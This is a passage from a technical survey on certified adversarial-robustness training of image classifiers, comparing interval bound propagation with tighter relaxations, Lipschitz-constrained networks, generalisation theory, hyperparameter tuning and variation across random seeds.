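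*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* attributes the loss to IBP, which regularises networks so severely that it limits their effective capacity. Several earlier results fit this view. Exact IBP bounds restrict the signs of the weights in dense linear networks. Across five training methods, clean accuracy fell as τ rose. Losses that rely less on IBP also recover much of the clean accuracy at small radii.

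De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe how a loose relaxation could reduce accuracy. If the relaxation includes outputs of the wrong class that no attack can produce, the training loss penalises a classifier that is already correct and robust. Training can then reduce the loss by making the classifier simpler but less accurate.

Tighter relaxations do not preserve more accuracy at large radii, so looseness is not the whole explanation. At 8/255, CAP, the tightest relaxation in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' comparison, had the lowest clean accuracy of all the methods (27.1%). Its rough loss surface may be the reason, in which case the effect of looseness on accuracy is hard to measure by changing the relaxation.

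Tightness did help when the attacker could move the image by a limited Euclidean distance instead of changing each pixel by a limited amount. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks withstood AutoAttack on the following shares of test images:

| Training method | Images withstood (%) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.2 |
| CAP | 55.3 |
| IBP | 32.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 22.0 |
| IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes | 15.1 |

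The paradox of certified training therefore does not extend to this kind of perturbation, probably because IBP encloses everything in boxes, which fit a round set of perturbations badly. But De Bartolomeis and colleagues used the training settings originally proposed for each method, and the IBP settings were designed for box-shaped perturbations, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

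Some certified networks need no convex relaxation, which makes them a useful check on the role of looseness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how these networks limit the speed at which their class scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When both changes are Euclidean distances, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

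(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

For example, if L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.8, this distance is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, or 36/255. Computing it takes only one ordinary pass through the network.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. Designers usually build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

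These networks also lose accuracy. Without extra training data, published examples designed for a Euclidean radius of 36/255 have typically reached 70 to 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In De Bartolomeis and colleagues' comparison at the same radius, CAP reached 60.1% and adversarial training about 84 to 85%. The architectures differ, so the ranking is only rough, but it suggests that avoiding relaxations recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

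The check is imperfect because a Lipschitz bound can also be loose. In the earlier network that computes 3x − x, the first layer has a spectral norm of √10 and the second √2. Their product is about 4.5, while the true constant is 2 and IBP's estimate is 4. For two layers that each have the weights [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the product is exact, but IBP's box is twice as wide as it should be. Brau and colleagues also point out that a score may change more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows, in which case the certificate understates the distance to the decision boundary.

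Some looseness is avoidable in principle. With two classes, the network could output the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certificate is exact. Every decision boundary has such a function, so the Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any two-class classifier. As with the approximation theorem for IBP, an accurate certifiable function exists whenever an accurate robust one does. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from the size or design of the network, the training data, or the training itself.

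### Generalisation to new images

Another possibility is that certified training learns less from the same data. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation*, found that certified networks had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than adversarially trained ones. They proposed two mechanisms:

- **Many relaxed constraints.** Certified training loosens the constraint that each ReLU places on its output, and the looseness adds up over many neurons.
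- **Alignment with the signal.** The signal direction is the shortest way from an input to the boundary between the classes. Perturbations in this direction remove the information that tells the classes apart, so overestimating them does the most harm.

Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres whose radii differ by 20, with the decision boundary midway between them. An attacker who moves a point by 5 towards the other sphere gets only halfway to the boundary. But a relaxation that more than doubles the effect of this movement includes outputs from beyond the boundary. The same overestimate would do little harm if the attacker could only move points along the sphere.

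The 2022 paper combines theory with experiments, while its fuller 2023 successor is purely experimental. In related theory for adversarial training, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows that training against attacks in the signal direction can reduce robust accuracy itself when there are few training examples. This result supports the importance of alignment, but it involves no relaxation, so it does not explain why certified training should lose more accuracy than adversarial training.

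The successor tests three factors by comparing CAP with adversarial training. The synthetic experiments use concentric spheres in ten dimensions, 500 training points and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

- To vary alignment, the researchers restricted the attacker to k random perpendicular directions. A larger k makes it more likely that one of them points towards the boundary. On the spheres, CAP's disadvantage grew to as much as 25 points in clean error and 45 in robust error. On CIFAR-10, it reached 15 and 5 points.
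- To vary the radius, they let the attacker move points by larger Euclidean distances. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, CAP's disadvantage in robust error grew from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 24.4 at 72/255.
- To vary the margin, the smallest distance between points of different classes, they moved the spheres closer together. The disadvantage grew to as much as 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error.

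All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that a more complicated boundary needs more linear pieces, which makes more neurons unstable and loosens the relaxation. They acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence remains correlational.

In the alignment experiment, every set of k directions includes the previous set, so raising k gives the attacker both more directions and better-aligned ones. An experiment that gradually rotated a single direction towards the boundary would separate the two effects.

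The effect of the radius also depends on the shape of the perturbations. On MNIST with the usual box-shaped perturbations, the network trained with Shi and colleagues' version of IBP was more robust to AutoAttack than the adversarially trained one, and its lead grew with the radius. Its robust error was 1.7% at radius 0.1 and 10.4% at 0.4, compared with 2.1% and 32.1% for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training still gave the lower clean error at every radius.

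Poor test accuracy need not mean poor generalisation in the strict sense of a large gap between performance on training data and on new data. A network that fits even its training data badly will also do badly on test data. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that CAP can fail on the spheres even though 500 points are plentiful in ten dimensions. The problem therefore seems to be more that certified training fails to find a good classifier at all than that it overfits.

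### Generalisation bounds

Few theorems address the generalisation of networks trained on relaxations. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove one for networks with a single hidden layer, using a semidefinite relaxation, which finds its bound by optimising over matrices. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose weights stay within fixed limits satisfies

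robust test error ≤ share of n training examples with a relaxed margin of at most γ + C/γ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The relaxed margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label, minus the relaxation's allowance for an attack. C measures how flexible the class of networks is. The perturbation contributes 2εb₁b₂/√n to C, where b₁ limits the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer and b₂ limits the total length of the output weight vectors.

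In practice, this bound can be far too large to be useful. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and first-layer weights with an average size of 0.03 has b₁ ≈ 2,350. With b₂ = 10, ε = 0.1 and 60,000 training examples, this part of C alone is about 19. Unless γ is above 19, the theorem's upper bound on the error is more than 100%.

*Bridging the Gap* and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) both object that such theorems do not bound the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust error on training and test data. The latter adds that the training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimises. That objection is weaker for certified training, which minimises a relaxed loss anyway. The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only one hidden layer and does not cover IBP or CROWN.

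An alternative by Khim and Loh is closer to IBP because it takes the maximum separately at each layer. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2024), this makes the looseness multiply from layer to layer.

Yin and colleagues also prove that robust learning gets harder as the number of inputs d grows. If only the spectral norms of the layers are limited, the complexity of the true worst-case loss contains a term of order ε√(d/n). In the one-hidden-layer theorem, limiting the sum of the absolute first-layer weights avoids this direct dependence on d. IBP training already pushes this sum down, because the radius of each first-layer interval is ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. So the theory, if anything, suggests that IBP training should generalise well.

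Adversarial training, by contrast, can have a very large generalisation gap. Yin and colleagues cite a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a robust accuracy of about 96% on training images and 47% on test images. The existing bounds thus give no reason to think that certified networks are less accurate because of a wider gap.

### Whole trade-off curves instead of single points

Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one choice of settings. A new method can then look better partly because of a more favourable choice of settings or more tuning.

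Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials each, in which Bayesian optimisation used the results so far to choose the next settings. The searches covered general settings such as the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the training radius and the loss weights. To save time, they estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers and ran a complete verifier, with 1,000 seconds per image, only on a selection of the best networks.

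The search improved most methods at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier results. The two networks they list gained 5.3 and 8.7 points of clean accuracy, and 5.9 and 3.8 points of certified accuracy, over the earlier results they were matched with. To check that their software was not responsible for the gains, the researchers retrained networks with published settings and got results close to the original ones.

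At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP were better when certified accuracy had priority. The differences were small, with certified accuracy ranging from 33.77% to 35.35% across the eight networks listed. On MNIST at 0.3, tuned IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above MTL-IBP's 93.73%.

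These figures are still optimistic, because the searches chose settings by their results on the test images, as earlier work had often done. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. At 2/255, every front was strictly worse than the one tuned on test images, and at 8/255 almost all were. Training on fewer images may have lowered accuracy too, but the results indicate that published figures overstate how well these networks perform on new data.

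Better tuning changes which differences a theory has to explain:

- At 8/255, the advantage of mixed losses over IBP in certified accuracy largely disappears. A theory of why they certify more images at that radius may be explaining an artefact.
- At 2/255, tuning revealed a difference that earlier work had mostly missed. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP led IBP by 1.1 points in certified accuracy and 0.1 in clean accuracy. In the networks tabulated above, it leads by 5.0 and 7.2 points.
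- On Tiny ImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67%, above both distillation methods. Nobody has tuned those methods equally thoroughly, so the benefit of distillation there is uncertain.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the paradox at large radii, because IBP's large lead over CROWN on the convolutional MNIST network remained after every change that Jovanović and colleagues made to the set-up. Poor tuning also does not explain most of the lost accuracy, since even after 300 trials per method, none of the listed networks exceeds 82% clean accuracy at 2/255 or 57% at 8/255.

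### Variation across random seeds

Networks trained with identical settings can also differ by chance, because a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this affects certification. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA dataset for recognising frost in images of Mars. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran a complete verifier on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

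| Dataset | Radius | Average share certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost. Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to see whether the same networks did well on both halves. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but as low as 31.1% on Mars frost. When a seed looks good on one set of Mars images, much of its advantage may therefore come from those particular images.

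Le and Cao compare these deviations with the largest improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. But the ten networks for each dataset were trained with ordinary rather than certified training, and the MNIST radii are far below the usual 0.1 to 0.3. The radii are also in the range where the share certified falls steeply. On MNIST, the average share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or 14%, in the radius at which networks stop being certifiable.

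Repeated runs of certified training have varied much less, but Jovanović and colleagues' best IBP run on the fully connected MNIST network was still 3.3 points above the average of ten runs. Many of the methods at 8/255 differ by a point or less, so a single run of each is too little evidence of a real difference.
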